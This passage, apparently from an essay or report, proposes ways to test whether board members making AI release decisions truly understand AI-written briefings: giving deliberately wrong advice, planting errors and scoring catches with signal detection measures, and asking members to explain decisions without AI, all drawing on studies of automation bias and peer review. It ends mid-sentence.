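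"Surrender" is a strong word for what Shaw and Nave measured. They count it whenever someone opens the chat and adopts a wrong answer, even if the person worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing.

### Cadets, physicians and caseworkers

Puzzles with a numerical answer are very different from strategic decisions. A few experiments have tested professionals or trainees on tasks closer to their work.

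*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university and came from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from three features, such as the shape of its wing tips. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

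The paper reports that the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Both rates are far below the 80% in the puzzle experiment. One likely reason is that everyone had to record a first judgement, which tends to make people follow wrong advice less often.

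Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", meaning not switching after correct advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups. The figure seems to include trials in which people had already identified the plane correctly and had no reason to switch, so it is poor evidence of distrust.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets were responding to a reason for trust, which is part of what warranted deference requires. Their training may not explain the difference between the groups, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

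The public sample came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Directors who have just started using AI may therefore be the most likely to rely on it too much. In the comparison with the cadets, however, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so a tester should record it without expecting it to explain much.

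*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which training did not protect physicians from wrong AI advice. All 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

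The physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than the average difference. Every physician had access to the AI, so the trial cannot show whether the second group would have done better without it.

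Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, did include a group without AI. They gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about the rules of a government food assistance program. The 31 who saw no suggestions got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at one of ten levels between 53% and 100%. Even chatbots that were right 53% to 73% of the time raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the best ones raised it by 27. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

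The formula above assumes that people treat the AI the same way however often it errs, so their accuracy should rise in a straight line as the AI improves. The caseworkers' accuracy followed that line at first, but began to fall below it when the chatbot was right about 80% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". With a perfect chatbot, caseworkers still got only 65% of the hard questions right, compared with 22% unaided. On a test that contained only wrong advice, the same reluctance to follow the chatbot would have raised their scores.

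Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on ministers, senior officials, executives or policy staff making strategic decisions. Researchers have compared how readily civil servants follow algorithms and human experts, but that is a different question. The OECD has identified automation bias in civil servants who use AI to design policy as a topic for future research. Any claim about how a board would respond to wrong advice is a guess based on studies of other people doing other tasks.

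### When following the AI is reasonable

A board member who followed wrong advice could argue that following it was sensible. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own in a choice between two options, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 36% of cases the AI is right and she is wrong (0.9 × 0.4), and in 6% she is right and the AI is wrong (0.6 × 0.1). The AI is therefore right in six out of seven disagreements, so without other information she should follow it every time.

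Shaw and Nave accept this point, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In August 2026, Medical Economics reported research in which adding a human check lowered performance on tasks where AI alone did better than people. So following the AI's advice often does not by itself show a lack of understanding. The member's reply is especially strong if the tester let her trust the AI's good record and then secretly made it wrong half the time, because she reasoned well from false information.

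But the 90% is an average over many cases, and she usually has documents about this one. Suppose a careful reader would find a serious contradiction between the documents and the advice in half of the cases where the AI is wrong, and in only 2% of the cases where it is right. Finding one multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by 25, so odds of six to one in the AI's favour become about four to one against. Someone who follows the advice anyway either missed the contradiction or did not see what it meant, and both are failures of understanding.

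The advice should be wrong for a reason that participants can find in the time they have. Kahn and colleagues applied this rule by measuring automation bias only in the easier rounds, where people could check the plane by eye. The tester should state honestly how often the AI is wrong and keep the share of wrong advice in the test close to that rate. Afterwards, the tester should ask everyone who followed wrong advice why they did so. "It has been right on nine in ten questions like this, and I checked its main source" is a good reason to have trusted the AI, even though the advice was wrong, whereas "it seemed thorough" is not. Following right advice much more often than wrong advice is better evidence of understanding than rarely following either.

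### Choosing the wrong advice

The recommendation has to be bad enough that independent experts would reject it on the evidence in the documents. It should be too cautious in some tests and too risky in others. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' own marks ended up 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as AI-produced. The study found no such difference when the score was too lenient. A board might likewise catch a reckless "release" but accept an overcautious "hold".

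It is harder to decide how often the advice should be wrong. If half of it is wrong, the tester collects data quickly, but people who notice several failures may stop trusting the AI. The test then measures how they treat a bad adviser. At the other extreme, the US health agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs.

One solution is to let people build trust in the AI first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to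 19.8%. Directors will not work through 50 cases, but they could use the system for a month before the test.

The plausibility of the wrong advice affects the result at least as much. People defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. A tester could therefore make almost any board look careless by burying the decisive evidence in an appendix. To prevent this, a few outsiders can look for the error beforehand, with the same documents and time limit. If hardly any of them find it, the case is too hard.

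Participants should know that they are in an exercise and that some of the advice may be wrong, and the tester should tell them afterwards which advice was wrong. Wrong advice must never reach a real decision. The warning will probably make them more careful than usual, so their follow rate in the test may understate the problem. None of the experiments above compared people who had received a plain warning with people who had not. Kahn and colleagues came closest by describing some advisers as still in testing, which made the cadets more cautious but had no such effect on the public.

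The last choice is whether to leave consulting the AI up to the participants. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw distinguishes showing people an AI's answer from letting them choose whether and how to use a live assistant. He recommends the live version, with the researcher controlling only the answer under test. That suits research on everyday use, but a board normally gets its briefing whether or not anyone asks for it. A realistic test would give every member in the advice conditions both the written recommendation and a live assistant for questions. The assistant has to defend the wrong recommendation and otherwise behave normally. Researchers can then see from the chat log who questioned the advice and on what grounds.

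### Scoring a decision without a single right answer

The puzzles, plane tasks and benefit questions all had right answers, but a release decision may not. The tester therefore needs advice that is wrong regardless of the member's values.

One way is to recommend a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than some alternative on any aim and worse on at least one. Imagine that the fictional company has built a medical model and the board has three options:

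| Option | Patients helped in the first year | Chance of serious misuse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for a year | 0 | 0% | $1 million |
| Sell directly to vetted hospitals | 50,000 | 1% | $4 million |
| Sell through resellers | 40,000 | 3% | $5 million |

Members with different values can reasonably disagree about the first two options, but the third is worse than the second in every column. If a member gives weights a, b and c to a patient helped, a percentage point of risk and a million dollars, direct sales beat resellers by 10,000a + 2b + c, which is positive for any positive weights. The wrong briefing recommends resellers and should spread these figures over several pages, since almost anyone would spot the problem in a table. If 5% of people choose resellers unaided and 35% do so when the briefing recommends them, the loss is 30 percentage points.

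This works only if the table contains everything members care about. Someone might prefer resellers, for example, because the resellers would take on the legal liability. The experts should look for such reasons in advance and rule them out in the case documents. The examiner should also ask anyone who chooses the dominated option why they chose it.

The other way is to recommend something that breaks a rule the participants have already accepted. In Gosciak and colleagues' questions, for example, whether a client can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment depends on age and disability, so changing a fact about the client can turn a right suggestion into a wrong one. A tester could do the same with a board whose policy requires two independent laboratories to test a model before release. Everyone reads an identical briefing recommending release, but one set of documents shows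 that both laboratories have reported, while the other shows that the second has postponed its tests. The advice is permissible in the first version and wrong in the second, and participants can't tell which from the briefing's wording.

Both methods detect only clear mistakes. A board could avoid every dominated option and every broken rule and still choose badly between two defensible courses. To learn more from each case, the tester can use the scoring scheme from the physician trial *Trust or Verify?* (registered by Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). Physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their preferred diagnosis and up to three next steps, and earned points for each part. Board members could do the same with options in place of diagnoses, and graders could mark their answers against the key. A member who rejected the wrong advice only because she dislikes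 AI would score lower on the evidence against that advice than a colleague who noticed the missing laboratory report.

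## Planting errors in a briefing and counting those caught

Planting errors in a briefing tests whether a reader notices particular flaws, even though the recommendation may be good. This is narrower than testing whether a board rejects bad advice, which it can do because the conclusion feels wrong, without being able to say which part of the briefing failed. Suppose the AI recommends selling the medical model directly to vetted hospitals, and independent experts agree. The tester changes one sentence to say that the outside laboratory had two weeks with the model, when it had only two days. A board member who votes for direct sales has voted well, but if she missed the change with the laboratory's report in front of her, she does not know how thin the evidence behind her vote is.

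Planting errors also yields more data than giving wrong advice, because each member makes one decision about a wrong recommendation but 40 judgements about a briefing with 40 claims. However, the tester may end up measuring proofreading, since someone can catch a misplaced decimal point without knowing why the company faces the decision.

### Choosing and inserting the errors

Experts first check all 40 claims against their sources and correct any mistakes. Otherwise a member who flagged one of these mistakes would be marked down for a false alarm. The experts then choose eight claims to plant errors in, which leaves 32 correct ones.

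A tester could choose which errors to plant from the kinds in the answer key. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a similar approach for trainee doctors. The researchers put ten errors into each of five published papers, matched the errors to a fixed curriculum in statistics and research methods, and chose older papers that the trainees were unlikely to have read. In place of the curriculum, a tester could use a list of what the board's briefings are supposed to contain.

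Each error also needs a severity rating. I would call an error major if correcting it would change the decision or a condition attached to it, and I would make at least half of the eight errors major. For example, presenting an inconclusive report as a pass in the briefing is a major error, while a wrong laboratory name is minor.

As with wrong advice, a careful reader must be able to find the planted error from the documents. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, altered some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos to see whether experts would notice. They threw out eight of the 34 altered ratings because the experts had no clear consensus on the right rating or because spotting the error took knowledge the video did not supply.

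If "two days" appears in three places in the briefing and the tester changes only one, a member can catch the contradiction without opening a source. That is a fair test of whether she reads for consistency, but it is easier than having to check the sources, so the tester should choose it on purpose. The AI's own past mistakes, if someone has recorded them, are the best models for realistic errors.

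It is hard to predict how difficult planted errors will be to catch. Litvak planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and had to discard the first set because it was too easy (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). In a programming experiment, the share of people who fixed a hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, *Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). That spread was not apparent in the pilot. Trying the errors on outsiders first will help, but testers should still compare members only on the same set of errors.

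During the test, each member rates every claim from 1 ("sound") to 5 ("wrong"). A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a flag and requires a short reason. The tester should ask members to report every problem, even if they already intend to reject the recommendation, and should tell them whether they may use AI to check the claims. If they may, the score measures how well each member and her tools perform together. Afterwards the tester reveals all eight errors, hands out a corrected briefing and asks each member whether any correction would change her vote.

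### Telling flawed claims from sound ones

The catch rate is easy to inflate, because a member who flags all 40 claims catches all eight errors. It reflects both how well a member distinguishes errors from accurate claims and how readily they flag claims. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

Suppose each claim raises some level of suspicion in the reader. Flawed claims raise more on average, but the levels overlap because some sound claims look odd and some flawed ones look fine. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages. When it is zero, the reader is no more likely to flag a flawed claim than a sound one. The response criterion is the level of suspicion at which she flags a claim. Two readers with the same sensitivity can have very different catch rates if one has a low criterion and flags anything that looks slightly off, while the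 other has a high criterion and flags only claims she is nearly sure are flawed.

To calculate both, the tester converts each rate into a z-score, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, higher rates have positive scores and lower rates negative ones. Then:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

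A positive c means that the reader is reluctant to flag, and a negative c that she flags readily.

| | Member A | Member B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Sound claims flagged | 3 of 32 (9.4%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| d′ | 0 − (−1.32) = 1.32 | 1.15 − 0 = 1.15 |
| Criterion c | 0.66 | −0.58 |

Member B catches nearly twice as many errors as Member A because she has a lower threshold for flagging, but she discriminates slightly less well. A chair might still want her on the board. She misses three fewer errors and raises 13 more needless queries, so she is the more useful reader if a missed error does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a needless query, which is probably true for a release decision.

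Eight errors are too few to rank the two members on sensitivity. The standard error of each member's d′ is between 0.5 and 0.6, several times the difference between their d′ scores. A perfect score is also a problem, because the z-score of 0% or 100% is infinite. When a participant made no false alarms, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added half a false alarm before calculating. A tester could likewise count eight catches out of eight as seven and a half.

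In the EduPanel experiment, 12 university-educated experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos alone on ten qualities. They then saw the AI's rating and reasons for each quality and marked how far they agreed. Dong and colleagues had told them that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its output on purpose. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the ratings the AI had got about right. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.1, close to Member B's, and the experts were about as reluctant to flag errors as Member A. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the planted rating was two points from the AI's real one on a five-point scale, 41% when it was three points away and 55% when it was four.

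The experts gave graded answers, so Dong and colleagues could also measure how often a planted error received less agreement than a correct rating, without choosing a cut-off for a "catch". This happened 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A tester who collects ratings from 1 to 5 can calculate the same measure, which does not depend on how readily a particular member complains.

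### Reviewers who stop early and facts that are missing

Medical journals have planted errors in papers for decades to find out what their reviewers catch. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial in which about 600 BMJ reviewers agreed to take part and received up to three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly three in ten. On the second paper, reviewers who had attended a one-day workshop or received a self-teaching package found almost one more major error than those with no training. Six months after the training, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

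These counts probably make the reviewers look worse than they were. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in a BMJ test recalled naming three fatal flaws and offering a fuller list if the editors wanted one. Counting errors would give that review three out of eight. Similarly, a director who discovers that no independent laboratory has tested the model doesn't need to find the other errors, so testers should report how many members found at least one decisive error as well as the total number of errors caught.

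That defence does not apply to every reviewer. Those who did not reject the BMJ papers had found less wrong with them. Fewer than 40% had noticed that the method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with more than 60% of those who rejected the papers.

Some BMJ reviewers looked up the topic and realised the paper was a version of one already in print. Some of them assumed it must be good, while others guessed that someone had put errors in it and so searched harder. For this reason, an old briefing that members might remember is a poor place to plant errors.

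Missing information is harder to test. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting text, and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. One was the removal of a paper's disclosures about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured.

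The models tested were from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Litvak also did not check whether the reviewers' other comments were right. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments, so it may have been a Member B. The pattern still matters for a board that has one AI system check briefings written by another, because the second system may correct wrong sums and contradictions but miss omissions, including alternatives and assumptions that nobody mentioned.

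The calculation above also cannot count omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to flag. Omissions need a separate question, such as "What should be in this briefing that isn't?", and experts can mark the answers against the key.

### Estimating the errors that nobody planted

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real ones a briefing contains. Software testers call this error seeding. The experts skip the initial clean-up, so the claims they leave alone stay as the AI wrote them, and check every flag afterwards to see which ones point to real mistakes. Suppose a member catches four of the eight planted errors and also finds three real ones:

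real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors caught = 3 × 8 ÷ 4 = 6

If a reader catches half of the planted errors, she has presumably caught half of the real ones too. So if she found three real errors, there were about six, and about three remain.

The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, but the real ones are probably harder. A tester plants errors that people can think of and verify, whereas the real ones have survived whatever checks the AI and the staff already made. Bowkis and colleagues warn that mistakes collect where reviewers are least likely to look, and that applies here too. If the member finds real errors only half as easily as planted ones, the three she found imply 12 real errors.

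The small numbers also make the estimate imprecise. Catching four of eight planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. With three real errors found, that range implies a total of between 4 and 19, before allowing for chance in finding those three. I would use the result to argue that a briefing still contains errors, but never to certify that it has none.

To learn which errors are common in published papers, Litvak suggests dividing the number of errors found of each kind by the catch rate for that kind. In a briefing, this can change the estimate considerably. Suppose the planted errors were four false facts, of which the member caught three, and four invalid inferences, of which she caught one. If the three real errors she found were one false fact and two invalid inferences, the estimate becomes 1 ÷ 0.75 + 2 ÷ 0.25, or about nine. As Litvak points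 out, the method fails for any kind of error that nobody catches. If nobody catches omissions, for example, the estimate will leave them out, however many there are.

### From noticing an error to acting on it

A member can flag a flaw and then vote as if she hadn't seen it. In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts seldom revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their ratings where the tester had planted an error and 17% where the AI was about right. The researchers conclude that people often recognise bad output without changing their own ratings.

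That result is less worrying than it sounds, because these experts had already rated the videos themselves, and those who rejected a bad AI rating usually had nothing to revise. The revision rate would be more informative if it covered only cases where the expert's own first rating was wrong. A board that has formed its view from the briefing, by contrast, ought to change its vote or at least add a condition when it finds a major flaw.

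Dissanayake and colleagues traced where error detection fails. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, exposed it at once.

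| How far people got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. Nearly everybody checked something, but the most common reason defects went unfixed was that the checks were irrelevant. Many people reran the example or asked the agent whether its own work was right. In five cases, people had the evidence on the screen but did not recognize what it meant.

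A board member who rereads the briefing, or asks the AI that wrote it whether it is sure, is doing the equivalent of rerunning the example. A tester can record the same stages by noting which source a member opened, what she concluded from it and how she then voted. This is much more useful than recording only that she missed the error, because a member who never opened the laboratory's report needs a different remedy from one who read "inconclusive" and took it for a pass.

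Confidence ratings would not have revealed the missed defects, because people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8). Better programmers also fixed more defects, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that knowledge of the subject protects people more than familiarity with the tool.

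A clearer layout may not help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display people use to review a web-browsing agent's work. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Rare errors and the airport experience

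Eight errors in 40 claims is far more than a good AI system would make. The board's usual briefing may contain one serious error or none, and people miss rare things more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Chen and Howe cite a laboratory version of baggage screening in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

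Much of the effect comes from the criterion. People who almost never find anything start to need more evidence before they report something, and they give up sooner. Studies disagree about whether sensitivity falls too. Suppose Member A's d′ stays at 1.32, but she becomes more reluctant to flag claims on ordinary briefings and flags only 3% of sound ones instead of 9%. Her catch rate then drops from 50% to about 29%. A test full of errors will therefore overstate how well the board catches errors in ordinary briefings, and the catch rate will be more misleading than d′.

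Real threats are rare, so airports add false ones. Their X-ray systems project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures of passengers' bags, typically in 1% to 4% of them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such projections seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more false threats also caught more real ones, so the measure has some validity. But screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the real ones, so a score of 90% on projected images does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of real weapons.

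One reason may be that some of the projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners judged 600 projected images and rated about a third as showing a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Screeners might then learn to look for signs of projection instead of weapons. Similarly, if a planted sentence in a briefing were blunter than those around it, or the only one without a source, a board would learn to look for those signs instead of errors.

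The airport figures also show how little one briefing can say about one person. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. Buser and colleagues found that a screener's score needed about 100 projections to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, and more than that for a decision about someone's job. They confirmed that reliability changed with the number of projections as a standard formula predicts:

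new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old test's reliability and k is the new test's length divided by the old test's. With eight errors instead of 100, k is 0.08 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.16. Combining four briefings over a year would raise it to 0.43. Board members may differ more from one another than trained screeners do, which would raise the reliability, but I would still not judge an individual on a few briefings.

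Projected threats are meant to keep screeners alert as well as measure their performance, but the evidence that they improve alertness is mixed. In Chen and Howe's experiments, students searched noisy images for a target that appeared in 4% of them. Adding images that always contained a target, and telling the students so, raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Students then searched longer before giving up (in the first experiment, 22.8 seconds rather than 13.5). They reported more targets but probably raised more false alarms too, and neither experiment showed convincingly that they had become better at telling whether a target was present. The effect of a single warning may also be brief. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came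 from just six people, so the evidence for this drop is weak.

### Planting errors in a real briefing

Planting errors in real briefings can show how carefully members read in their everyday work, which a simulated decision cannot. Airports can plant fake threats in baggage screening because they are easy to retract. The screener presses a button, the system immediately identifies the threat as a projection, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. An error in a briefing is harder to retract because members forward the briefing, quote it to colleagues and form opinions from it before they see a correction, and the correction may not undo those effects.

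I think live planting is defensible only if the members have agreed to it in advance, as a general practice with no dates given, and only if the tester can guarantee that no one acts on the error. In practice that would require:

- A sealed list of every planted error with its correction, which two people outside the team that runs the AI system hold.
- Numbered copies that members cannot forward, and no planting in anything that goes to a regulator, an investor or the public.
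- A reveal before the discussion starts, with a corrected briefing that marks each change.
- Written confirmation from every member, including anyone absent, before the board votes.
- Immediate withdrawal if the meeting moves forward, an incident occurs or someone seems about to act on the briefing early.

Even with these rules, the withdrawal of a planted flaw could fail, so the tester should plant only flaws that would do little harm if it did, though these are also the least worth testing. Live planting can measure whether members read closely, but major errors should be tested in simulated or replayed decisions, where they can't hurt anyone. The tester can also get the estimate of real errors without exposing the board to planted ones. A week before the board receives the briefing, the tester gives the seeded copy to a separate group of reviewers, then corrects the real errors they find,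 removes everything planted and sends the board only the clean version.

The effect on trust is harder to predict, because none of these experiments measured whether people trusted the organisers less afterwards. When one participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study learned that a solution had failed, they suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second round. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% between rounds, though practice may explain some of the increase. On a board, the same suspicion could do damage, because a member who finds a real error may assume that the tester planted it and will remove it. Every flag should therefore get an answer before the vote, whether or not it matches the sealed list.

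Members may also make the opposite mistake and relax once the planted errors are revealed. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system shows no projection in it, which is one reason airports still need covert tests with real items. Similarly, when the tester announces that all eight planted errors have been removed, members may conclude that the briefing is now correct. The tester should tell them that nobody has verified the other claims.

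Asking for consent makes the test less realistic, and researchers have differed in how much they disclose. Schroter and colleagues told the BMJ's reviewers that the papers were part of a study. Chen and Howe announced their extra targets because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. Dong and colleagues said only that the AI could be wrong. Directors are legally responsible for what they approve, so I would tell them that some briefings contain planted errors. I would also keep individual catch rates off their records. A member who expects a penalty for each miss can protect herself by flagging everything, and the board would then spend its meeting on 32 sound claims.

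## Asking decision-makers to explain and defend a decision without AI

A board member could catch every planted error in a briefing and still be unable to say why the company should release the model. Asking her to explain and defend the decision without AI is meant to show whether she can. This takes up busy people's time, so an organisation may prefer a quick form asking members how well they understood the briefing, but their answers are a poor guide to what they understand.

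### Why self-ratings fail

The classic evidence that people overestimate their understanding is an experiment that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, tried a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings had fallen. This overestimate, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found it in experts as well as novices.

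Much of what a board needs to know about a release is how things work, such as how vetting customers reduces misuse, and members are likely to overrate their understanding of this. The wording of the form can make the problem worse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people often confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, so a director who says she understands the model may only mean that she knows what it is for. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever a search engine or an AI could easily tell them. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding, so the previous agenda item could lower a member's rating of how well she understands the briefing.

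Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported the same illusion about public policy in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. People who had to explain in detail how a policy would work lowered their estimates of how well they understood it, and their views became more moderate. Neither happened when people listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy. FORRT's record of replications lists two attempts to replicate the paper, and both failed. In one of them, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three close replications and found no significant result for any of the key effects. A chair should therefore not expect an examination to make the board more moderate. Asking for mechanisms still makes sense, because someone can list reasons for a vote without knowing how the proposal would work.

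An AI assistant can leave people thinking they understand more than they do. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) gave 85 students and recent graduates one of four AI assistants to help them learn an academic concept and solve a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their own understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded. Those with an ordinary assistant rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 on average, but they had the lowest grades of the four groups on both tasks, with 1.90 out of 3 for the concept and 1.40 out of 4 for the puzzle.

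Another assistant asked people to explain each answer in their own words and then corrected them. These people rated their understanding of the concept lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36 out of 3. Their ratings matched their performance more closely than those of the other three groups. The largest improvement was on the puzzle, with an assistant that gave hints instead of solutions.

The four groups' grades on the concept did not differ significantly, and on the puzzle only the group with hints did significantly better than the group with the ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant also gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries that the other three offered, so it is unclear which feature helped. Everyone had an AI, so the experiment did not test whether people would have learned more without one.

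### Finished work from people who cannot explain it

The quality of the work people produce with AI is, like self-ratings, an unreliable measure of their understanding. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In the study, 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists at a large technology company spent 30 minutes using an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving. Without guidance, the agent built the stand-in from the same figures it then used to make predictions, so the model looked about 90% accurate without being tested on who actually left.

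Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who submitted them noticed it. The researchers also checked whether participants could answer five questions about their own work, such as what the stand-in was and which data the model used. Two designers with little data science experience submitted complete work but scored zero on these questions.

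Seven of the sessions ended in understanding, by the researchers' classification, and 12 in a finished product:

| How the session ended | Completeness of the work | Validity of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 23% | 62% |
| Finished product | 74% | 52% |

People with more expertise in data science averaged 51% on the five questions, compared with 22% for the others, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts who scored low had left most of the work to the agent.

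Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses, because the sample was small and from one company, and participants had only half an hour. The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off. It left out questions about steps a participant had not reached, so people who built less had less to explain.

In another half hour, participants worked without AI on a flawed plan and a flawed analysis. More than half caught most of the faults visible in the text. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the correlations were around −0.005, which is practically zero. Catching that fault required comparing a sentence with the numbers behind it. An examiner should therefore ask board members what the evidence shows as well as what the briefing concludes. Ma and colleagues recommend that anyone who assesses people on work they did with AI use a short defence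 or a live discussion.

### Writing down what one does and does not grasp

Barrett and colleagues' method has two parts. Experts first write an Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is good enough for this particular decision. It begins with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, and the experts then check four things:

- whether the parts of the argument support one another
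- whether evidence backs the claims
- whether the simplifications are true enough for this decision
- whether the argument agrees with outside knowledge and, where it doesn't, whether anyone has explained the difference

They also look for places where the argument holds together only because someone left out an awkward fact or smoothed over an expert's dissent.

The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, in roughly these steps:

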